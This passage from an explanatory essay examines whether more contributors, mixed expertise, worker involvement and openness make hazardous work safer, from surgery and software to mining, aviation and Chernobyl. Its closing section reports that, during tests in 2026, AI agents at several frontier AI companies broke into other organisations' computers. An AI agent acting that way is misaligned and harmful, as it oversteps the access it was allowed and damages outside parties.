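- **Measurement.** Ontario's researchers relied on administrative records, which can miss complications that trained observers would find.

The Ontario result rules out a halving of deaths, but its margin of error includes a reduction of about 20 percent. If the observed drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, there were roughly 60 fewer deaths in three months.

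A later programme in South Carolina somewhat supports the explanation based on use. Haynes and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, followed 14 hospitals that completed a long course on introducing the checklist. Their death rate fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent over three years, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. But the 14 hospitals volunteered, and hospitals that finish a demanding safety course might have improved without it.

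### Teams of stars

Surgical studies measure deaths and complications, but research on star teams mostly measures performance, such as rankings or matches won. Its findings apply to accidents only if the teamwork that improves performance also prevents errors.

Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein (2011), in *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth*, studied groups of Wall Street stock analysts. They counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine had ranked them among the best. Groups with more stars did better up to a point, but beyond it more stars made them less effective, even after allowing for individual performance. The pattern was strongest when the stars covered similar industries. A plausible reason is that people with high status and overlapping expertise compete over who decides.

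Swaab, Schaerer, Anicich and colleagues (2014) described a similar pattern in sport in *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*. National football teams and American professional basketball teams appeared to do worse once the share of top players passed a certain level, but baseball teams, whose players depend less on one another, did not. The basketball teams with the most talent also coordinated less well.

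The statistical method can produce such a peak even when the data contain none, because the researchers fitted a parabola, which has to turn down somewhere. Suppose teams score 0, 8, 10, 10 and 10 points when 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of their players are stars. Adding stars never hurts these teams, but the best-fitting parabola peaks at 11.1 points when about 71 percent of players are stars, then falls to 9.4 points at 100 percent. In *Never Too Much*, Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the basketball data with methods that allow the curve to level off. They found diminishing gains from additional talent, but no convincing decline.

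So there is good reason to expect diminishing returns from adding stars, but much less reason to expect harm. The evidence that stars depend on their colleagues is stronger. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that star analysts who changed employers performed worse on average for at least five years, but those who brought teammates with them showed no significant decline.

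### Mixed expertise

*Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit* (Leape et al., 1999) reports a hospital experiment that directly measured the effect of mixed expertise on errors. A senior pharmacist joined the doctors' morning rounds in one unit. Preventable injuries from prescribing errors there fell by two-thirds, from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days, while a similar unit without the pharmacist did not improve. Doctors accepted nearly all of the pharmacist's suggestions. The pharmacist helped by knowing about doses and interactions that the doctors overlooked, not by being a better doctor. The study was small and covered only one hospital.

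Joint reviews before surgery may help in a similar way. *The effects of a preoperative multidisciplinary conference on outcomes for high-risk patients* describes meetings where specialists from several fields discussed dangerous operations. When a meeting changed the surgeon's plan, the change was usually to a smaller operation or to no operation. The study shows that the other specialists influenced decisions, but not that they prevented deaths.

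Across teams in general, the benefit of mixed expertise is small. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.13 between the quality of a team's work and diversity in job-related characteristics, such as expertise and education, which would account for less than 2 percent of the variation between teams. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than 600 reports and found that job-related, demographic and cognitive diversity each had an average correlation below 0.1 with team performance.

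These averages measure performance rather than errors, and they combine very different tasks. A pharmacist helps with prescriptions by knowing things about drugs that the doctors don't. Adding a pharmacist to a team of bridge engineers would make the team more diverse but wouldn't help it catch errors.

### A theorem about diversity

The best-known theoretical argument for mixed groups is Hong and Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). Their model has a finite list of possible solutions, with a single best one, and everyone agrees on the value of each. Each person starts from some solution and improves it until they get stuck. Group members take turns, each trying to improve on the solution where the others stopped.

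Hong and Page proved that if the pool of candidates is large enough, a random group of some size will outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. The theorem makes four main assumptions: nobody replaces a solution with a worse one; nobody can reach the best solution from every starting point; wherever the group is stuck short of the best solution, at least one type of person can improve on it; and one type of person is better on average than all others.

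Suppose an engineering problem has four possible designs worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and a group is equally likely to start from any of them. Ann and Ben have different methods.

| Starting design | Ann reaches | Ben reaches | Both together reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 37.5 | 27.5 | 40 |

Ann is a much better engineer than Ben, but two people who use her method still get stuck at 30. A pair with one person using each method solves the problem from every starting point. In a very large pool, many people use Ann's method, so a group of the best individuals contains only people who use it. If both methods are equally common, random groups of two average 36.3 points, which is worse than that group, but random groups of three do better than it, with an average of 38.1.

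In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as stated and needed a further condition, that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that the corrected theorem was trivial because it compares a group large enough to contain every method with a group whose members all use the same method, which sometimes fails. In the example above, choosing the best two people would also produce the perfect team if the pool contained only one Ann and one Ben.

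Thompson also criticised Hong and Page's computer simulation, which does not rely on clones. The simulation arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value up to 100. Each problem-solver looked for higher values at three fixed distances ahead. A group of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged about 94.5, while a group of the ten best individual solvers averaged about 92.6. Thompson attributed the random group's advantage to randomness, which is known to help computer searches, rather than to diversity.

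Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the simulation used randomness only to produce groups with varied methods, and that this variety explained their success. His reply answers the criticism of the simulation but doesn't make the theorem less obvious. Even an obvious result can remind an employer that the ten highest scorers on one test may all have the same blind spot.

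The simulation also leaves little room for expertise, which is a more serious problem for those who want to replace experts with a mixed group. Its values are random, so a method that works well on one problem is not especially likely to work on the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) made the values less random, so that nearby solutions had similar values. Ability then carried over from one problem to another, and groups of the best individuals could outperform random groups.

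The theorem also concerns the quality of solutions, and its first assumption, that nobody can make a solution worse, rules out accidents. It implies that an additional member can't do harm, even if they don't help. The assumption is reasonable for people reviewing a design on paper, who can ignore a bad suggestion. It does not fit people handling plutonium or live bacteria, because one person's mistake can injure everyone before a colleague can correct it.

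## In software, do more contributors mean more faults?

Many software projects record who made each change, and some also record who reviewed it, so researchers can study writing and inspection separately. Anyone can inspect an open-source project's code, but usually only a few people can approve changes.

Most of this research counts faults instead of accidents. A fault is a mistake in the code, and a vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could exploit. Programmers usually create vulnerabilities by accident, but the harm that follows usually comes from misuse.

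### What many reviewers can do

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. In a longer version, he claimed that if enough people test and work on a program, they will quickly identify almost every problem, and the solution will be obvious to someone.

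More reviewers make a fault more likely to be caught, by the same arithmetic that makes an accident more likely with more developers. If each reviewer independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing a fault, ten reviewers have a 65 percent chance of catching it and fifty have a 99.5 percent chance. These figures assume that every reviewer reads the code and that they don't tend to miss the same faults.

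Raymond's law concerns how quickly people find and fix faults, not how many people should make changes. On that question, Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Both could be right if a project has many reviewers and few authors.

### Developers and vulnerabilities in Linux

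Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested whether files that more people had changed were more likely to be vulnerable. They started with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and later added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. Meneely, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, his 2011 doctoral thesis, gives these figures:

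| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a known vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers per vulnerable file | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average developers per other file | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average changes per vulnerable file | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |
| Average changes per other file | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |

In Linux, 44.4 percent of the files that nine or more developers had changed were vulnerable, compared with 2.9 percent of the others. The pair's first paper, in 2009, reported that the heavily shared files were 16 times as likely to be vulnerable. But those files made up only 9.5 percent of all vulnerable files, so fixing every one of them would have left most of the vulnerable files unfixed. When the pair repeated the analysis on all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four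 times as likely to be vulnerable as the rest.

These results do not show that extra developers caused the vulnerabilities. Vulnerable files had also undergone far more changes, and each change could introduce a mistake. Suppose every change has a 0.75 percent chance of creating a vulnerability, whoever makes it. The chance that a file is vulnerable would then be 3 percent after 4 changes and 22 percent after 33. Files with many changes also tend to have many authors, so the number of authors would be strongly linked to vulnerabilities even if it made no difference. In the real data, 36 percent of the Linux files with 33 or more changes were vulnerable.

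File size and age can also make it look as if more contributors cause more faults. A long file has more places for faults, and more people have a reason to edit it. More people have had time to work on an old file, and researchers have had longer to find its flaws. Important files may also attract more programmers and more people looking for vulnerabilities, which matters because Meneely could count only the vulnerabilities that somebody had found.

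Other studies suggest that familiarity and coordination matter as well as numbers. Meneely found that files were more likely to be vulnerable if groups of developers who did not otherwise work together had edited them. A study listed in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to 124 changes over 17 years. A change was twice as likely to have contributed to a vulnerability if its author was new to that code.

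In a five-year study of a large networking product at Cisco, larger teams and steady growth were associated with better quality later on, and periods of accelerating growth with worse quality. This fits Brooks's point about training, since a team can train newcomers only so fast. The association between larger teams and better quality also counts against a simple rule that fewer developers are better.

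### Who owns the code

In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Microsoft researchers Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied whether code in Windows Vista and Windows 7 had fewer faults when one person was clearly responsible for it. They analyzed binaries, which are program files or shared libraries that can each combine hundreds of source files. They measured ownership of a binary as the share of its changes made by the most active contributor, and counted anyone who made less than 5 percent of the changes as a minor contributor.

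Binaries with many minor contributors, or without a strong owner, tended to have more faults before release and more failures afterwards. Bird and colleagues used regressions to compare ownership with size and complexity, and concluded that ownership was related to faults in both systems.

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, also examined Microsoft's organisation chart. They tried to predict which of 3,404 Windows Vista binaries, containing more than 50 million lines of code, would be prone to failure in the first six months after release. Their eight measures included how many engineers had edited a binary, how many of those had left the company, and whether most of the edits came from one manager's group. An average of 31 engineers worked on each binary carried over from an earlier version of Windows, making 465 possible pairs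 who might need to talk. Only two of the 31 had worked on the same binary in Windows Server 2003.

The organisational model identified 84.0 percent of the failure-prone binaries, and 86.2 percent of those it flagged were failure-prone. For a model based on how much the code had changed, the corresponding figures were 79.9 and 78.6 percent. Models based on complexity, test coverage, dependencies or earlier bugs identified no more than 70 percent of the failure-prone binaries.

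A good prediction does not show that reorganising the engineers would have prevented failures. One of the eight organisational measures, the number of edits, was also one of the three measures in the code-change model, so some of the organisational model's accuracy may come from how often the code changed. Physical distance seems to have mattered little. Another study of Vista, which Meneely describes, found no significant difference in failures between binaries built by teams in one place and those built by scattered teams.

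### When others repeated the ownership studies

The link between code ownership and faults varied when researchers looked beyond Windows. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, found the link in Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, but it was stronger in some than in others. Foucault and colleagues then studied open-source Java projects, by file and by package, and could not confirm the general pattern.

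Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, argued that the open-source study used an unsuitable cutoff for minor contributors. The study kept the 5 percent cutoff, although single files have far fewer changes than whole binaries. Someone who changes a file once falls below 5 percent only if the file has more than 20 changes, and most of the Linux files had far fewer.

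Greiler and colleagues raised the cutoff to 50 percent and studied Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. After adjusting their measures for size, they again found more bug fixes where ownership was weak. They left bug fixes out when counting each person's changes because they thought fixing bugs was a poor indicator of ownership, but including them made little difference.

However, the new cutoff changes what the study measures. Under the 50 percent rule, three people who each make a third of the changes to a file are all minor contributors, even if they know the file thoroughly. The original rule used the term for people who had barely touched the code. At the level of single files, the typical model also found only 38 percent of the files with bugs. The evidence for a link is fairly strong inside Microsoft but weaker elsewhere, and none of these studies assigned programmers to code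 at random.

### Do more reviewers find more faults?

Meneely and other colleagues studied code review directly in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviews had missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after adjusting for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

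The first result probably doesn't show that reviewers do harm, because programmers may ask more colleagues to check a change that looks risky. The second result is more useful because it suggests that reviewers need security experience, which an ordinary programmer may lack.

Qu (2026), writing on a company blog, reports that a few skilled "super-reviewers" fixed about 15 percent of Linux kernel bugs in 2010 and about 30 percent in 2020–2024. Bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when their own author fixed them and 2.59 years when somebody else did. Qu attributes the difference to authors' knowledge of their own code. But authors are also more likely to still be on the project when a bug is young, so the gap does not measure the value of that knowledge.

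Official inspection can miss flaws too. RIT's list includes a 2010 study in which researchers attacked two electronic health record systems, one open source and one proprietary. They exploited common flaws that official certification tests would not have detected.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In theory, competing teams make different mistakes. Engineers tried to exploit this with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer accepts the majority's answer. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two programs will rarely be wrong at the same time.

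In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss their work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it, and then ran on a million more. They checked its answers against those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

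Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Their counts of joint failures can be used to calculate how well a majority vote would have worked. The table shows averages over all possible groups of three programs, where a vote counts as failed if at least two of the three were wrong.

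| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | 1 |
| Three programs voting, actual failures | 37 |

Voting would have made failures about 19 times rarer than with a single program, a large benefit. But an engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have expected failures to be about 640 times rarer, and would have badly underestimated the remaining risk.

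The students made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved at least two programs. Programs from different universities still shared faults, and the one written by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

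Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not apply to others. Most of their programmers also had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Still, the experiment is good evidence that separate work does not guarantee independent errors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot establish independence for systems with the strictest reliability requirements. If a system is allowed only one failure in a billion hours, testing a single copy for that long would take more than 100,000 years.

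The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. Versions written by the same model may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did, because the model's training is the same for each.

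### Heartbleed

In April 2014, engineers disclosed a serious flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, was in a feature for checking that a connection was still open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If someone sent a single word and claimed it was 64,000 characters long, the server returned the word along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

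A doctoral student wrote the feature, and one of OpenSSL's few regular developers reviewed and accepted it. The code was public for about two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found the flaw. Millions of people depended on OpenSSL and anyone could read its code, but hardly anyone was paid to do so. In the formula for reviewers, n is the number of people who actually read the code, which was probably very small for this feature.

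A closed project could have made the same mistake that caused Heartbleed, and fewer outsiders would have been able to look for it, so the bug is not evidence that secrecy would have been safer.

### The xz backdoor

The attack on xz, an open-source tool for compressing files, was misuse from the start. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan gained the authority to publish new versions. Two versions that Jia Tan published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let the attacker take control of many Linux servers.

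Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on xz, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoor reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems.

The xz case supports restricting who may change important code, but very few people already had that power over xz. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan and has not been publicly identified, spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. Requiring a second trusted person to check every release would have been a better defence than allowing only trusted people to publish one.

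Openness helped Freund investigate, but reading the public code might not have been enough to find the backdoor. The attacker hid part of it in files that looked like test data and included the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release. Freund found it because he was measuring something else and was curious about a small delay. His discovery shows what an outsider can contribute, but a security system cannot depend on such luck.

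### AI reviewers

AI systems can now read large amounts of code that volunteers have neglected. They have also reportedly found vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and Firefox, which skilled people had examined for years. In January 2026, OpenSSL fixed 12 vulnerabilities in one set of updates, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them. In March, Mozilla and the AI company Anthropic reported that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

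These results are good evidence that AI can find faults that human reviewers missed. They do not show what share of the remaining faults it finds. AISLE and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in such results, since both sell AI systems. Attackers can use similar tools, so finding a flaw improves security only if the developers fix it in time. Reviewers who all rely on the same model may also overlook the same flaws.

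More vulnerability reports can slow the work down, because somebody who understands the code has to check each report and write a safe repair, and many open-source projects have only a handful of people who can do that. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports after receiving too many worthless ones, many of them written with AI.

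## What do workers, outsiders and openness contribute to safety?

The developers of curl received more reports than they could check. In many hazardous workplaces, by contrast, people notice a danger but stay silent, or speak up but have no power to act. Giving workers a say in safety does not change who may do the work. For example, a union can win existing miners the right to inspect their mine and to stop work in it.

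### Unions in coal mines

The United Mine Workers of America, the main American miners' union, runs health and safety committees at individual mines. Committee members do their own inspections, accompany federal inspectors and train other miners. In extreme cases they can shut down a dangerous section of the mine, a power the union won in an agreement with an association of coal companies.

Research on the 1970s and 1980s found no evidence that unions reduced injuries, and several studies found more reported injuries at union mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, re-examined the question using records from 2,645 American underground mines between 1993 and 2010. The records included hours worked, so she could compare injury rates, and she adjusted for differences such as mine size, age, productivity, location, and recent injuries and penalties.

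| Type of injury | Rate at union mines compared with non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% lower |
| Traumatic injuries, including deaths | 24% lower |
| All injuries | 15% higher |
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% higher |

Within the margin of error, the estimated reduction is 29 to 83 percent for deaths and 14 to 32 percent for traumatic injuries, which include fractures, burns, cuts and amputations. Non-traumatic injuries include those that build up slowly, such as damage from repeated movements.

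Morantz attributes the opposite results to differences in how mines report minor injuries. Deaths are hard to hide, but a miner can choose not to report a sore shoulder. Non-union miners may fear reprisals, and some unions may encourage doubtful claims. Union mines reported 391 injuries for every death and non-union mines reported 175, which is consistent with a difference in reporting. The gap could also mean that accidents at non-union mines were more often fatal. Either way, someone who looked only at total injuries would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous.

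Unions were not assigned to mines at random, so the comparison could be biased in either direction. It understates the benefit if miners at the most dangerous mines were the keenest to unionise, and overstates it if the companies that cared least about safety fought unions hardest. Union miners were also older, and people in the industry told Morantz that they were more experienced and better paid. Following mines that gained or lost a union would not have helped much, because only about 6 percent of mines did, and roughly half of those had a major disruption around the same time.

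Adjusting for past injuries could also bias the result in either direction. If union mines report more of their injuries, a non-union mine with the same recorded history is actually more dangerous, so the adjustment exaggerates the benefit of unions. But if unions prevent injuries, the adjustment hides part of that benefit. The result for deaths is also less certain than the result for traumatic injuries. When Morantz added confidential data on geology and ownership for 1998 to 2010, the result for deaths was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in two of three versions. Other researchers cannot check the analysis from her files because the government does not let her share the data on union status.

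The benefit of unions was concentrated in large mines. Among the largest quarter of mines, those with unions had 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries, but there was no clear difference among the smaller half. Small mines may have too few people to run an active committee. The difference was small in the mid-1990s and grew to about a third after 1998, which might partly explain why earlier researchers did not find it.

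### Safety committees in Bangladesh

A union also changes pay and job security, so the mining data cannot isolate the effect of a safety committee. A randomised trial in Bangladesh, where the law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, comes closer to doing so. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau worked with 29 multinational clothing companies that had agreed to enforce this law on their suppliers. According to Boudreau's 2020 draft, 41 of 84 garment factories were chosen at random to have the requirement enforced.

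Enforcement improved compliance with the law and Boudreau's measures of safety, without reducing wages, employment or productivity. Boudreau found the largest improvements in well-run factories, while badly run ones did not improve and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. The trial is good evidence that committees can improve working conditions, but it was too small to show whether they prevent deaths. The factories' customers also backed these committees, and most committees do not have that support.

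### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had descended too early after misunderstanding an instruction from air traffic control. That October, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and survived. They told their company, but NASA (2021) notes that there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

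The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union said the reports could not go to the FAA, since it could also punish the people who made them. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) instead. The FAA provides most of the money, but NASA (2017) says it pays for the director itself to keep the system independent.

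Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can send reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, both experienced aviation staff, screen each report within five working days. They may call the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, remove any other identifying details, and destroy the original. Selected reports go into a database that anyone can search.

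People who report safety problems have two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. It also waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report a violation within ten days, although it can still record that the violation happened. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and involved no accident, crime or lack of competence, and if the person had no other violation on record in the previous five years.

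NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends alerts to those who can. It had issued 7,436 by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. In 2023, an alert led Los Angeles airport to agree to enlarge and move a painted X on a closed piece of pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway. After another alert, the FAA arranged to correct pilots' and controllers' charts that showed different directions for a holding pattern near Chicago. These repairs are small, and nobody can say how many accidents they prevented, but they deal with hazards before an accident forces an investigation.

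The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023. Flying became much safer over that period, so the 22-fold increase in reports does not measure a rise in danger. People report more when they know about the system, trust it or want protection from a penalty, and several people may report the same event. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that staff do not verify the reports. The FAA therefore advises against using them to measure trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

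NASA also tried to measure safety rates directly by surveying pilots, but that did not work either. Wood (2009) reports in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that reviewers concluded nobody should use the results to measure safety rates or trends.

Many airlines now run their own reporting programmes under agreements with the pilots' union and the FAA. FAA's *NASA Reporting* calls these systems "closed" because outsiders cannot take part. They can reveal patterns within one company that a national system would miss, but on their own they would keep warnings inside that company, as happened at United in 1974. NASA therefore also accepts reports forwarded from the airlines' programmes.

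### Chernobyl

Confidential reporting helps when operators know about a hazard that experts are unaware of, but at Chernobyl it was the experts who knew about the hazard and the operators who did not.

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which water flows through a large block of graphite to cool the uranium fuel. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Steam absorbs fewer, so under some conditions more steam meant more power, which made more steam. Operators controlled the power with rods that absorb neutrons. A length of graphite hung below each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, there was a column of water below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so lowering the rods to stop the reactor could at first speed up the reaction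 in that part of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

Soviet engineers had several warnings. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 pointed to weaknesses in the design, but the staff at Chernobyl did not learn its nature or causes. In late 1983, engineers measured the effect of the control rods while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The project's scientific leadership warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might increase the reaction. In 1984 the chief designer told every plant with RBMK reactors that it intended to limit how many of the 211 rods operators could raise completely, but it never imposed the limit. Many of those involved apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

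A rule required the operators to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. Nobody had explained to them that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown dangerous. Their deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that they thought the rule helped them spread power evenly through the core. Dyatlov had supervised the test that ended in the accident and had good reason to defend the staff, but the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) supports his account on this point. The control room also had no gauge for the equivalent number of rods, and a computer about 50 metres from the operators' console needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

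On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. Reactor power had fallen far below the planned level, and they had raised most of the control rods to restore it. Later calculations put the reactivity margin at the equivalent of 8 rods. The test began at 1:23:04, and nothing unusual happened for about half a minute. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons nobody has established. Calculations suggest that power rose to several tens of times its previous level within about five seconds. The fuel broke apart and steam destroyed the reactor.

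Four months later, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an unlikely series of violations. They did not mention the defect in the rods. The IAEA's safety advisers found the account plausible and repeated much of it. Western analysts then had trouble reproducing such a large surge in their calculations and began to suspect the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987, and a later Soviet commission documented what the designers had known. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers published a revised account.

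| What the advisers reported in 1986 | What they reported in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed |
| Operators broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| An automatic shutdown signal that operators blocked would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
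| Operators left too few rods in the core | True, but they did not know why it was so dangerous |

The revised account put more weight on the design and on the lack of independent review, but it still criticised the operators for improvising new test conditions when the reactor was in a state nobody had analysed. Dyatlov rejected much of the remaining criticism. In another article in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that cooling water entering the core close to boiling, one of the conditions the advisers objected to, was unavoidable in normal operation.

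Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because the designers had written to the plants about the rods. But nobody had explained to the operators what this meant for them, and their instructions did not take account of it. The IAEA's advisers believe that an independent review would surely have uncovered the design defects, but the designers had already found the rod defect and nobody could force them to fix it. The Soviet nuclear regulator was only three years old and belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity.

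### Dangerous information

Openness also has risks, because a report that explains how something went wrong may also explain how to make it go wrong on purpose. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publication, and both papers appeared in full. One difficulty with withholding the details was that nobody had a practical way to give them only to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

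Much of the information that prevents accidents can be shared with little danger. Knowing that a control rod has a faulty tip does not help anyone build a bomb. The officers at Sverdlovsk could have told doctors to treat patients for inhaled anthrax without revealing how the plant grew the bacteria. Software flaws are harder to disclose safely, because the description that lets a programmer repair a flaw also lets an attacker use it.

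When the details really are dangerous, inspectors with security clearance can examine them and publish only their conclusions. The United States has done this at its nuclear weapons plants since Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The board publishes recommendations, which the energy secretary must respond to but can reject. However, cleared inspectors are few and often come from the field they inspect, so they may share its blind spots. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the inspectors are strict, which is also true of the peer reviewers of American reactors. Clearance also excludes uninvited outsiders like the engineer who found the xz backdoor.

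Delayed disclosure gives the people responsible time to repair a fault before it becomes public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives developers 90 days. Without a deadline, a delay can become permanent. Chernobyl's designers measured the effect of the control rods more than two years before the accident. Delay is wrong when people are already in danger and could protect themselves if warned, as in Sverdlovsk. It also does not help with a method for making a pathogen more contagious, because there is no repair to wait for.

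### Blame

People who expect punishment hide their mistakes. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that this makes accidents a poor source of information about human error, because a surviving crew member may have too much to lose by admitting a mistake. Near misses are more common, and the people involved survive to describe them. Protected reporting collects these accounts, and the two million reports that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received are good evidence that protection persuades people to report.

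ASRS gives reporters only narrow protection, though. The FAA's promise binds only the FAA, so an employer who learns of a mistake in some other way can still act on it. Removing names hides who reported when there are thousands of crews, but in a plant with one reactor and four people on shift, colleagues will know who wrote the report. ASRS is also not meant for whistleblowing, so it suits a pilot who misread a chart better than an engineer who thinks management is about to make a fatal decision. The engineers who objected before Challenger's last launch did so openly, and their managers overruled them.

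### Unqualified reviewers

Outsiders can waste experts' time with worthless warnings. The Aviation Safety Reporting System limits this waste by letting anyone in aviation report a problem but having experienced analysts decide which reports need attention. Somebody has to pay those analysts, though, and they can dismiss a correct warning that looks foolish.

The risk is greater when a reviewer can also intervene. A coal mine that halts unnecessarily loses some production, so it makes sense to let miners stop work if they suspect danger. Elsewhere, stopping can be dangerous. At Chernobyl, pressing the shutdown button probably helped destroy the reactor, and the submarine Thresher lost the power it needed to surface when its reactor shut down. In systems like these, anyone with the authority to stop the work also needs to know how to stop it safely.

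## What have the accidents at frontier AI companies shown?

Frontier AI companies employ the kind of people who could still develop AI if it were restricted to experts. In 2026, several of these companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs or using websites, without a person approving each step. The break-ins were accidents because no one at the companies intended them, although a person who deliberately did the same things could be prosecuted.

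### Few developers, and why

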